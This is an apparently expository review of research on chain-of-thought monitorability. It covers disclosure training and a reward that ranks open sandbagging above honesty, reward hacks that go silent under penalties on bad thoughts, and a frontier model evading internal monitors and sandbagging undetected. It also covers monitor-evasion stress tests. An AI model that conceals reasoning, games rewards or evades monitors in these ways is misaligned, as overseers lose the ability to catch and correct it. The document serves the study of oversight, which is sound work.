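Suppose the model has written "I choose B because". The copy gives a 5% probability to a word that begins a mention of the user's suggestion without guidance, and 45% with it. An equal mixture sets the target at 25%, so training makes the mention more likely at that point. Reasoning tokens have weights from 0.3 to 1, which are higher where guidance changes the probabilities more. Answer tokens have zero weight, so training acts directly only on the reasoning, as the gradient from the MI reward does. The model also trains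 on prompts without interventions, which should help preserve its ordinary behaviour.

### A reward for open misbehaviour

The reinforcement learning version uses GRPO with four rollouts per prompt. A single language model judges each rollout in two separate calls. In one, it reads only the answer and decides whether the target outcome occurred. In the other, it reads only the CoT and decides whether the model both adopted the intervention as a reason and committed to the target outcome. The two verdicts determine the reward:

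| | CoT adopts the intervention and commits to the target | CoT does not |
|---|---|---|
| Target outcome occurs | +4 | −2 |
| Target outcome does not occur | −2 | 0 |

For example, a prompt might ask how many cookies are left when someone buys two dozen and eats three, then ask for a deliberately wrong answer. The model gets +4 if it writes "the test penalises expertise, so I will answer 20" and answers 20. It gets −2 if it invents a faulty calculation to justify 20, and 0 if it declines the request and answers 21.

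The reward therefore ranks open sandbagging above honesty, and honesty above concealed sandbagging. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, so the effect on honest answers depends on the other rollouts in the group. In a group with three honest answers and one case of open sandbagging, the average reward is 1, and training makes the honest answers less likely. If the sandbagging is concealed instead, the average is −0.5, and training makes the honest answers more likely.

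This reward favours revealing misbehaviour, but it can also encourage misbehaviour for the model to reveal. The MI reward has no built-in preference for bad or good outcomes. Encouraging misbehaviour is less dangerous in a research model that no one will deploy. A developer using the method on a real product could give open and concealed misbehaviour the same low reward and reward accurate disclosure separately, but a model might then gain by hiding the misbehaviour from the grader that judges outcomes.

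The reward can also teach a model to claim an influence that played no part in its answer. This can happen with the answer cues, which make up a third of the training pairs, because the user's suggested answer is always correct. A model that works out the answer independently and truthfully says so gets −2, because it reaches the target outcome without adopting the suggestion. If it credits the user's suggestion instead, it gets +4. Guided fine-tuning avoids this problem because its guidance explicitly allows independent agreement.

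In one test, the prompt describes a VPN app that is marketed as privacy-friendly but collects its users' data. It warns a product manager that the app may get fewer downloads unless privacy is a selling point, which would hurt the manager's chances of promotion. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to put downloads ahead of honesty, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After reinforcement learning, it still promoted the app's privacy, but it wrote in its CoT that the instruction "overrides the ethical implications of the deception". Three monitors, each judging four times, detected the prompt's influence once in twelve attempts before training and every time afterwards.

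### An outcome with a cue may have another cause

To test whether a monitor can detect an influence, experimenters need to know when that influence affected the model's output. They usually can't tell from a single rollout, because a model that gives the answer suggested by a hint might have given the same answer without it.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 80 of 100 rollouts with a hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of the 80 answers. A monitor reads the 80 CoTs and reports that the hint mattered in 48 of them, so its observed recall is 48/80, or 0.6. The quantity of interest is its causal recall, the share of hint-caused answers that it detects. If the hint caused exactly 60 answers, there are two extreme cases:

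- All 48 detections are among the 60 caused answers. Causal recall is 48/60, or 0.80.
- The monitor flags all 20 answers that would have occurred anyway, which leaves 28 detections among the 60. Causal recall is 28/60, or about 0.47.

The usual score, from *Monitoring Monitorability*, is the higher figure. It is 1 once the monitor flags as many rollouts as the hint must have caused, no matter which rollouts it flags. A monitor that flagged 60 of the 80 would score 1, although its causal recall could be as low as 0.67.

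For the general case, let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the outcome rates with and without the intervention, with $p_1 > p_0$, and let $t$ be the observed recall. The smallest possible share of outcomes that the intervention caused is

$$R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

The true share, $\pi$, can be larger than $R$, because the intervention may also prevent the outcome in some rollouts where it would otherwise have occurred. Let $r_c$ be the causal recall and $r_n$ the monitor's detection rate on the remaining outcomes. The observed recall is an average of the two:

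$$t = \pi r_c + (1-\pi)r_n.$$

Since $r_n$ is unknown, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible causal recall, $t/\pi$, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest, $1-(1-t)/\pi$. The range is widest when $\pi$ is as small as possible, so replacing $\pi$ with $R$ covers every case:

$$\max\left(0,\frac{t+R-1}{R}\right) \le r_c \le \min\left(1,\frac{t}{R}\right).$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The lower bound is (0.6 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75, or 0.47, and the upper bound is 0.6/0.75, or 0.80. If the hint had really caused 72 of the 80 answers, the range would be 0.56 to 0.67, which lies inside these bounds.

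More rollouts would make the estimated bounds more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them. That would require knowing what the same rollout would have produced without the hint, which reusing a random seed doesn't guarantee. The bounds do meet when the outcome never occurs without the intervention, or when the monitor detects all or none of the outcomes.

Causal recall also leaves out some cases in which a model uses a hint. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a model follows a correct hint 80% of the time and would have been right without it 25% of the time. The hint changes the outcome in only 60% of cases, because in another 20% the model follows it to an answer it would have reached anyway. An honest CoT would mention the hint in that 20% too.

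Melody Guan, Yuxiang Xie and Bowen Baker of OpenAI published equivalent bounds on 20 October 2026 in *Beyond g-mean²*, a research note on additional monitorability metrics. Fu and colleagues derived their bounds independently and had released code for the lower bound six days earlier. The agreement matters because OpenAI created the original score and reports it in its system cards.

### From recall to a monitorability score

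*Monitoring Monitorability* penalises monitors that flag everything by using g-mean², the product of recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the metric, points out that if 99.9% of cases are positive, a monitor that flags every case has an F1 of about 0.999 but a g-mean² of zero.

For tests with an intervention, the original version multiplies the upper bound on causal recall by the geometric mean of specificity with and without the intervention. Fu and colleagues used only specificity with the intervention, because specificity without it varied little between models. They also calculated a score from the lower bound. If specificity were 0.9 in the example above, the two scores would be 0.72 and 0.42.

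Small samples can make either score misleading, because a hint with no effect can appear to have one by chance. OpenAI had this problem in a sandbagging test, where monitorability seemed to collapse late in a training run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the model rarely sandbagged by then, so the score mostly reflected ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the rollouts for each problem to check that the intervention has a clear effect, and the other 40% to calculate the score. After about step 600, too few problems passed this check to report a score.

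Fu and colleagues used a looser filter. They sampled eight rollouts with each intervention and eight without it, and kept a problem if the outcome was more frequent with the intervention for both the original and the trained model. If an intervention had no effect on either model and the outcome occurred half the time, a problem would pass by chance about 40% of the time for one model and 16% for both. Some of the scores may therefore come from problems where there was no influence to disclose.

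### Gains on average, with large differences between tasks

The researchers trained each of the three models with each method, then scored the results with three monitors that were not used in training. This gave 27 comparisons with the original models. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. The table gives the range of changes across the three monitors, on a scale from 0 to 100.

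| Model | Method | Change in upper-bound score | Change in lower-bound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Guided fine-tuning | +6.5 to +8.6 | +6.9 to +8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning | +2.8 to +7.9 | +2.9 to +13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | On-policy self-distillation | +4.2 to +8.9 | +3.4 to +7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Guided fine-tuning | +2.0 to +3.7 | +4.0 to +6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning | +0.8 to +5.8 | +0.1 to +6.1 |
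| Qwen3.5-9B | On-policy self-distillation | 0.0 to +5.4 | +1.7 to +4.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | Guided fine-tuning | +7.4 to +19.5 | +4.6 to +14.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | Reinforcement learning | +9.2 to +30.5 | +5.8 to +25.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | On-policy self-distillation | +2.8 to +11.4 | −0.2 to +9.3 |

Mistral had the most room to improve, since its original upper-bound scores were between 43 and 48, while those of the Qwen models were between 59 and 76. The table doesn't show which method is best, because fine-tuning ran for four passes through the data, compared with one for the other methods, and was also tuned more.

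The count of 27 overstates how much evidence there is, because there are only nine trained models, each from a single training run, and the three monitors read the same rollouts. The averages also don't always cover the same tasks before and after training. For Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the monitor, the average after training includes a contract task on which the original model has no score and leaves out maths sandbagging, on which the original scored 79. On the ten tasks with both scores, the gain is 1.0 point instead of 2.8. Comparing only tasks with both scores also turns three small gains from reinforcement learning into losses of less than a point, one on the upper-bound score and two on the lower-bound score. The large gains for Mistral are unaffected.

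Results on individual tasks vary far more than the averages. After guided fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B gained more than 35 points on deception with every monitor, but it lost 31 points on contract questions when GPT-OSS-120B was the monitor. The choice of bound can also reverse a result. On logic problems with a suggested answer, self-distillation raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper-bound score by 12.5 points and lowered its lower-bound score by 6.2, with GPT-OSS-120B again as the monitor.

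The choice of monitor can matter even more. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-4B's upper-bound score on science sandbagging fell from 80 to 24 with Llama3.3-70B as the monitor, but rose from 87 to 99 with GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who tested with only one of these monitors could have misjudged how readable the new reasoning was.

Neither score penalises the false credit that the reinforcement learning reward encourages. If a model credits the hint every time it gives the suggested answer, observed recall is 1, and so are both bounds. Specificity doesn't correct this, because it covers only rollouts in which the target outcome didn't occur. A model that credits the hint every time would therefore get the same score as one that credits it only when it mattered. Fu and colleagues therefore describe their gains as improvements in measured monitorability and don't claim greater faithfulness.

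### Teaching disclosure before the model learns to cheat

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use verbalization fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that a model that later learns to exploit a flawed reward will say so. They also check whether models name influences that did not affect their answers.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. When a cue changed the model's answer but the CoT didn't mention it, they took the model's reasoning from the same question without the cue. Claude 4 Sonnet edited this reasoning slightly so that it gave the cued answer and named the cue as the reason. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples for two types of cue. They then used reinforcement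 learning to reward the model for following seven types of cue, including five not used in the fine-tuning.

The next table gives results for those five. "Ignoring cues" is a comparison method that fine-tunes the model to reason as if the cue weren't there.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Influenced answers that name the cue, at the end | Undetected hacks, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
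| None | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring cues | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |

During reinforcement learning, all three models learned to follow the cues more than 99% of the time, so the whole benefit came from disclosure. Before that stage, training a model to ignore cues had looked better than training it to disclose them, with 2.5% undetected hacks against 6%. The flawed reward then undid the training to ignore cues, because models had to follow the cues to earn it. They did not have to hide the cues, and in the model trained to disclose, the share of influenced answers that named the cue rose from 43% after fine-tuning to 94% after reinforcement learning.

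This result is more encouraging about whether the effect persists through later training than the MI experiments, where the added stage came last. But this reinforcement learning did not penalise disclosure. If a monitor had lowered the reward for admitted hacks, training would have discouraged the model from admitting them.

Turpin and colleagues tested for false credit by measuring whether the model named a cue when the cue had influenced its answer and left it out otherwise. Balanced accuracy rose from 68% to a peak of 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began to name the cue almost every time. By the end, the model also followed the cue every time, so naming it was usually correct but no longer helped distinguish influenced answers from independent ones.

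They also warn that verbalization fine-tuning could make complex hacks more likely. Their cues were simple enough to exploit without reasoning, but when a hack requires planning, a model that has learned to discuss hacks in its CoT may find some it would otherwise have missed.

Peter Hase and Christopher Potts proposed a related method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). The training signal is based on predicting how the outcome would change if the question were altered. Like the causal bounds, the method is aimed at the difference between what a model did and what it would have done otherwise. Fu and colleagues note that both the training and the tests used only multiple-choice questions with two options.

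### Known influences or general informativeness

The disclosure methods and the MI objective differ mainly in what a developer has to know beforehand.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Other models used in training | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI post-training | No labels for training, though choosing the settings may require some | None | Compressed reasoning, concealed code hacks, denied product defects, harmful requests |
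| Guided fine-tuning | Known influences and written guidance | One that screens and edits responses | Influences stated in the prompt |
| Reinforcement learning for disclosure | Known influences and a target outcome for each | One that judges every CoT and answer | Influences stated in the prompt |
| On-policy self-distillation | Known influences, guidance and some honest reference answers | None beyond a frozen copy of the model | Influences stated in the prompt |
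| Verbalization fine-tuning | Known cues and the wrong answers they suggest | One that edits CoTs and one that checks for disclosure | Cues that predict a flawed reward |

Counterfactual simulation training also needs altered questions whose outcomes the developer can determine, so it too starts from known influences.

The reinforcement learning version depends most on a monitor, because it rewards CoTs that the judge classifies as disclosure. It resembles the direct reward for monitor accuracy that MacDermott and colleagues tried, but it also gives the highest reward to misbehaviour that the judge recognises. The model can earn reward by writing phrases that satisfy the judge, whether or not they are true. Guided fine-tuning and self-distillation do not create this pressure, because their training signal does not include a monitor's verdict on the model's own rollouts.

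Fu and colleagues object that the MI objective can reward information unrelated to what a monitor looks for, as the earlier Lean4 results also suggest. Targeted disclosure avoids this problem when the developer can list the influences that matter, but it protects much less against a motive that nobody thought to include in the training data.

The disclosure tests are also easier in one respect, because the influence is written in the prompt and the monitor knows which influence and outcome to look for. In the coding test of the MI objective, the monitor had to recognise a hack that nothing in the prompt had suggested. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether their trained models disclose such behaviour, or whether they would still disclose an influence when told to hide it. They also didn't run the MI objective on their tasks, so there is no direct evidence on which approach makes a given model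 easier to monitor.

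## What other training and new architectures do to monitorability

Anwar and colleagues added their training stage to models of up to 120 billion parameters, always as the last stage of training. A frontier model would have had much more pretraining and reinforcement learning before this stage, might have a different architecture, and might be trained further afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, but models' growing ability to do difficult work without writing it down has a stronger effect, making their reasoning harder to monitor.

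### Monitorability often rises early in training

Developers train most reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs with tests. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) measured how this training affects monitorability when the reward depends only on correct answers and format. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with GRPO for 800 steps on maths, code, science or instruction-following tasks, or mixtures of these.

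They then added hints to test questions and used Qwen2.5-32B as a monitor to look for the hints' influence in the CoT. The score is g-mean² (recall times specificity). The table averages both models' scores over science, code and some general-knowledge questions.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
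| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because each uses the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The later gains are measured from that same peak, so they probably look too small.

The gains also depended on the data. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code. Instruction-following data helped most when it came after other training. Adding 600 steps of it to models already trained on the other three kinds of data raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the DeepSeek model. Training on instruction-following data alone was less reliable, and the DeepSeek model peaked at only 0.388.

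This makes instruction-following data a useful baseline for the mutual information (MI) stage, which also comes after other training. A developer would want to know whether the MI reward does better than a few hundred training steps on instruction-following data, which many developers already use.

Across checkpoints, ability and monitorability were positively correlated in some subjects and negatively in others, and the pattern differed between the two models.

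### Why the scores rise

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of responses a model gives, and Xiong and colleagues think this explains much of the gain in monitorability. Checkpoints with lower entropy were usually more monitorable. For the DeepSeek model on medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82.

They also examined attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. In more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, while the answer drew less on the reasoning. The hints are in the prompt, so a model could score well on monitorability by staying close to the prompt, even if its CoT had little effect on the answer.

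To test for this, the researchers swapped the conclusion at the end of a CoT and checked whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on hints also tended to follow the swapped conclusion. This pattern was less consistent for the DeepSeek model, so some of its gain may not reflect reasoning that determines the answer.

The narrowing also leaves less for MI training to reward. If 16 rollouts split evenly between two answers, perfectly informative CoTs carry 0.69 nats, but if the split is 15 to 1, they carry only 0.23. After a lot of reinforcement learning, fewer prompts may therefore be useful for the MI stage, at least where answers are short, though programs and other long outputs would still vary.

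### Reasoning length, model size and difficulty

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study by Guan and colleagues that found longer CoTs easier to monitor, also compared models of different sizes. A developer can often get the same performance from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The researchers found the smaller model easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. They call this extra computation a monitorability tax. Larger reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability at the scales they tested in 2025. The researchers could also improve monitoring after the fact by asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its replies.

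Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum response length during training and found that raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. Guan and colleagues, who got what looks like the opposite result, varied how much models reason when they are used, rather than the length limit during training. A generous limit in training may teach a model to write more text without adding much that a monitor can use.

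The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. The average score was 0.39 after training on easy maths problems, which the model already solved at least half the time, and 0.21 after training on hard ones. On maths questions, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. The researchers suspect that the model solved hard problems too rarely for training to make its reasoning consistent.

Harder test questions also gave lower scores. A model that can't solve a problem may take the hinted answer, and it doesn't need to write that down. The lower scores may therefore be consistent with the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues, in which difficult tasks force a model to reason in writing.

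### Safe-looking answers can produce safe-looking reasoning

Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. They suggested training with monitors that see only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, shows that reasoning can still become less revealing in two ways with such monitors.

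A model that learns to make its answers look safe may learn to make its CoT look safe too. To reduce this risk, developers can have one model write the CoT and another write the answer, so that training on answers doesn't change the model that reasons.

The second route is through the reward. Suppose a model is more likely to mention a forbidden shortcut in its answer after discussing the shortcut in its CoT. CoTs that omit the shortcut then get higher rewards on average, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. The mitigation is to apply the penalty for unsafe-looking answers only to the answer tokens, while the ordinary task reward still trains the reasoning.

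*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a LessWrong post on the same work, reports that the mitigations improved monitorability in two of three settings, with equal or better task performance. It concludes that preserving monitorability is harder than people had thought.

Developers routinely train chatbots to give answers that people find acceptable, so this pressure is hard to avoid. Applying the penalty only to answer tokens would fit well with MI training, which already applies the MI gradient only to CoT tokens, but some spillover into the CoT would remain.

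### Better text prediction and work without a chain of thought

Measuring monitorability directly requires examples of misbehaviour, which are hard to collect for every model and training method. OpenAI therefore tracked two proxies in its November 2026 study, performance without a CoT and CoT controllability. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model before post-training) and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase CoT controllability.

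Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it assigns probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ actual tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If training raises those probabilities to 1/8, the perplexity falls to 8. Developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity because models that predict text better tend to be more capable at nearly everything.

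In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without a CoT. Draganover argues that lower perplexity reliably increases this ability and that architectural changes can increase it further. The post ends by asking all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to no-CoT ability in their models, as OpenAI has done.

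This correlation can't show that perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have had more training. The distinction matters little to developers in practice, since larger models and more training also improve capabilities. If the relationship holds, better pretraining will keep increasing the number of tasks a model can do without a CoT, whatever the developer does to the CoT later.

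Performance without a CoT matters because it shows how much a model could do before it has to write any reasoning down. This measure can overstate the risk, because a model that can work silently may still write its reasoning down. It can also understate the risk, because a model could do the innocent parts of a harmful task in writing and only the incriminating part silently. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, compares the CoT to a notebook that the secret police can read, which a person plotting a revolution could still use for train schedules as long as they never wrote down the plot.

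Controllability matters because it could help a model keep evidence out of its CoT, but a model with good control might have no tendency to deceive anyone. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as they scale.

### Control over the chain of thought in frontier models

The evidence on controllability changed considerably during 2026. In March, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their CoTs, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and additional post-training reduced it. OpenAI judged that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time.

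GPT-6 Astra was much better at controlling its CoT than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card figures for CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, which removes most of the effect of length. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of these CoTs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. For comparison, the MI stage left a compressed model's control roughly unchanged, at under 10%.

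High control isn't unique to OpenAI's latest models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong comments, reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model current in October. Nobody noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its CoT. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When researchers gave it a secret maths task too hard to do without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the task.

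OpenAI attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence. The LessWrong post agrees that this explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large for intelligence to be the only cause. Astra's performance without a CoT also jumped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long maths problems take humans when Astra can solve half of them without a CoT. The post puts the result at about 30 minutes, whereas its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on the model's general ability. AISI cautioned that the estimate may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

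In December, AISI warned more broadly that the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) and the report by Taylor and colleagues base this warning on tests of frontier models before their release. AISI had predicted in a May report, *Loss of Oversight*, that the foundations of oversight would erode without intervention.

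### Architectures that reason in internal states

A looped Transformer sends each token through some of its layers several times, a technique also called recurrent depth. For example, a model that runs 60 layers four times can do 240 steps in sequence before it has to write anything. More radical designs would pass internal states from one token to the next, so a long chain of reasoning might never appear as text.

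The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to share details of the architecture later, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). He expected CoT monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The reports and his replies suggest that Astra uses some looping, but not enough for long hidden chains of reasoning.

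Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calls looping a tiny architectural tweak. He points to Nanbeige 4.2, an open model whose developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off and that more passes barely helped. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Astra's architecture gives a reason to worry anyway, which is that a developer could train a looped model with few passes and then run it with many. Making an ordinary model deeper slows down its whole training, which limits how deep developers go.

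Depth may also be a poor guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an outside test in which Astra used no reasoning tokens. The tasks it could complete half the time were about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's, although its depth is at most twice GPT-4's. Better pretraining could explain the rest of the gap, as could a form of looping that simple depth counts miss.

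*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asks companies to measure and publish this kind of information, including opaque serial depth. This measure, taken from Google DeepMind, is roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a model can perform without passing through readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* argues that the measure distinguishes today's models, even much larger versions of them, from designs that carry hidden states through an entire context.

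The proposal covers internal prototypes as well as released models, provided they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators could verify the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. To catch changes that measuring depth would miss, Redwood also suggests checking whether a new method improves performance without a CoT more than its effect on overall performance would predict.

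Companies would also run stress tests. The simplest test prompts the model to carry out a harmful side task without a CoT monitor noticing. Stronger versions optimise the prompt or fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Redwood Research considers some fine-tuning necessary, because a model might otherwise hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on the test. The same tests would suit a model after MI training, since they measure whether it can still conceal something when it tries.

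### When the written reasoning is optional

MI training can make a model more likely to write informative reasoning, but it can't make that reasoning necessary. Later training on problems the model can't solve without a written step favors keeping that step. But if the model can do the step silently, a later penalty on length could remove it from the written reasoning without hurting performance.

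Silent ability could also weaken the MI reward, because the model computes the reward from its own probabilities. Suppose a CoT says only "use the second approach", and the model can work out an entire program from that. The program is likely after this CoT and unlikely after the others in the group, so the CoT gets a high reward. A weaker monitor may be unable to predict what the program will do. The conditional constraint wouldn't help, because the reference policy is an earlier copy of the model with nearly the same silent abilities. What *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* calls the monitor's information gap would grow while the reward stayed high. The researchers earlier suggested computing the reward with another model's probabilities, which might help here if that model were weaker.

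More encouragingly, the MI reward can work when the CoT is optional, at least on simple tasks with models that weren't resisting it. In the earlier coding experiment, the Qwen model solved almost as many problems without a CoT as with one, yet the reward still made its reasoning more complete. The customer-support agent needed little reasoning to give a one-word answer, and MI training made its denials much easier to detect.

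Nobody appears to have tested MI training on a looped architecture or on a model as capable as Astra of working without a CoT. Anwar and colleagues used GPT-OSS models and smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models. Whether the training works on a model like Astra is a practical question for OpenAI, which found that Astra seemed unable to make itself more monitorable when prompted to. The company lists training methods that encourage monitorability among its current projects. A useful experiment would apply the same MI training to several models with increasing ability to work without a CoT, and check whether the training helps a fixed, weaker monitor less as that ability increases.

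## Arguments for and against training the chain of thought

If models' reasoning will become less informative anyway, developers have to decide whether to intervene. They are commonly advised not to reward or penalize the chain of thought, because doing so may teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Anwar and colleagues' method goes against this advice, though its reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning looks to a reader.

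### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

The main evidence for the advice is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that a model penalised for bad thoughts can keep misbehaving but stop writing about it. Anwar and colleagues accept this result, and the starting model in their coding experiment had been through this kind of training.

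For example, suppose a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a hard programming problem. Three are honest failures, three hack the tests after stating the plan, and two hack the tests without mentioning it. Passing the tests earns 1 point, and stating a plan to hack them loses 1 point, a penalty meant to discourage hacking. The honest failures and the open hacks all score 0, and the two silent hacks score 1. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, 0.25, so training makes the silent hacks more likely and the other six attempts less likely.

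Baker and colleagues' alternative is to train only against monitors of the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* described how this can still indirectly make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for one of its Gemini 4 models, gives a newer example in a passage that Cheng quoted on LessWrong. To estimate the effect of training on the CoT, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end.

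If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, the figures work out like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Silent hacks | Hacks mentioned in the CoT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 11 | 89 | 100 |
| End of training | 46 | 80 | 126 |

Hacks that weren't visible in the reasoning became about four times as common, while visible ones fell by only a tenth. Most hacks were still visible at the end. But a monitor that searched for particular words might have lost much more of its ability to detect them.

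In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the thoughts caused the decline in the first run. But this compares only two runs, and the excerpt doesn't describe exactly what the first one rewarded.

### A reward with no monitor to evade

Anwar and colleagues reply that their reward doesn't forbid any content or point the model to a particular monitor to evade. They present the added stage as extending the current practice of protecting the CoT, not replacing it.

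The stronger part of this defence concerns omission. In the example above, a hack received an extra point when the chain of thought left out the plan. The MI reward is usually lower when the plan is left out, so training encourages the model to include more about its output in the chain of thought.

That is a reason to write down what it will do, but not why. Split the CoT into a plan $Z_1$ and a motive $Z_2$. The information they carry about the output $O$, given the prompt $X$, is

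$$I(O;Z_1,Z_2\mid X) = I(O;Z_1\mid X) + I(O;Z_2\mid X,Z_1).$$

If the plan in a chain of thought (CoT) already determines the output, a mutual information (MI) reward gives the model nothing extra for stating its motive. For example, a model that writes "return 4 for the first input and 9 for the second" earns no more by adding that it aims to fool the tests. The reward doesn't punish the model for stating its motive either, which is an improvement on a penalty for bad thoughts. But if some other pressure, such as a limit on length, leads the model to omit its motive, the MI reward won't correct this.

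The method isn't completely free of monitors, because the researchers used a monitor's recall and false alarms to choose among four divergence budgets in the coding experiment. This is weak pressure, since a choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information and the monitor played no part in the thousands of training steps. A developer who ran hundreds of variants and kept the one that scored best with a monitor would apply much more pressure.

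The larger gap is that Anwar and colleagues haven't tested the recovered models under renewed pressure to evade a monitor. In their earlier work, the MBPP model went back to concealed hacking after about 400 steps under a monitor reward. Someone could train the recovered model the same way and compare the number of steps. If it learned to conceal its hacks much faster, the added stage would have suppressed the habit without removing it. One reason to expect this is that the recovered model still wrote mostly bad code when the researchers gave it the old model's reasoning.

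### An untrained chain of thought as a held-out test

Another argument for leaving the CoT alone, raised on LessWrong, is that developers need some evidence that hasn't been shaped by training. Good behaviour during training is only a proxy for good behaviour in high-stakes use, and developers need such evidence to judge whether one will lead to the other. A CoT that nobody has rewarded is a good candidate because it was never shaped to reassure anyone. Another signal could serve the same purpose, and several would be better, as long as developers never trained on them or on anything similar. This argument applies even if training the CoT wouldn't teach a model to conceal anything.

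Training a model's chain of thought to look clean can make a clean audit weaker evidence that the model has no hidden aim. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden aim. Without such training, reasoning looks clean in 20% of audits of models with a hidden aim and 95% of audits of honest models. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to about 2%. If training raises these rates to 90% and 99%, more models pass, but a clean audit lowers the probability only to about 9%.

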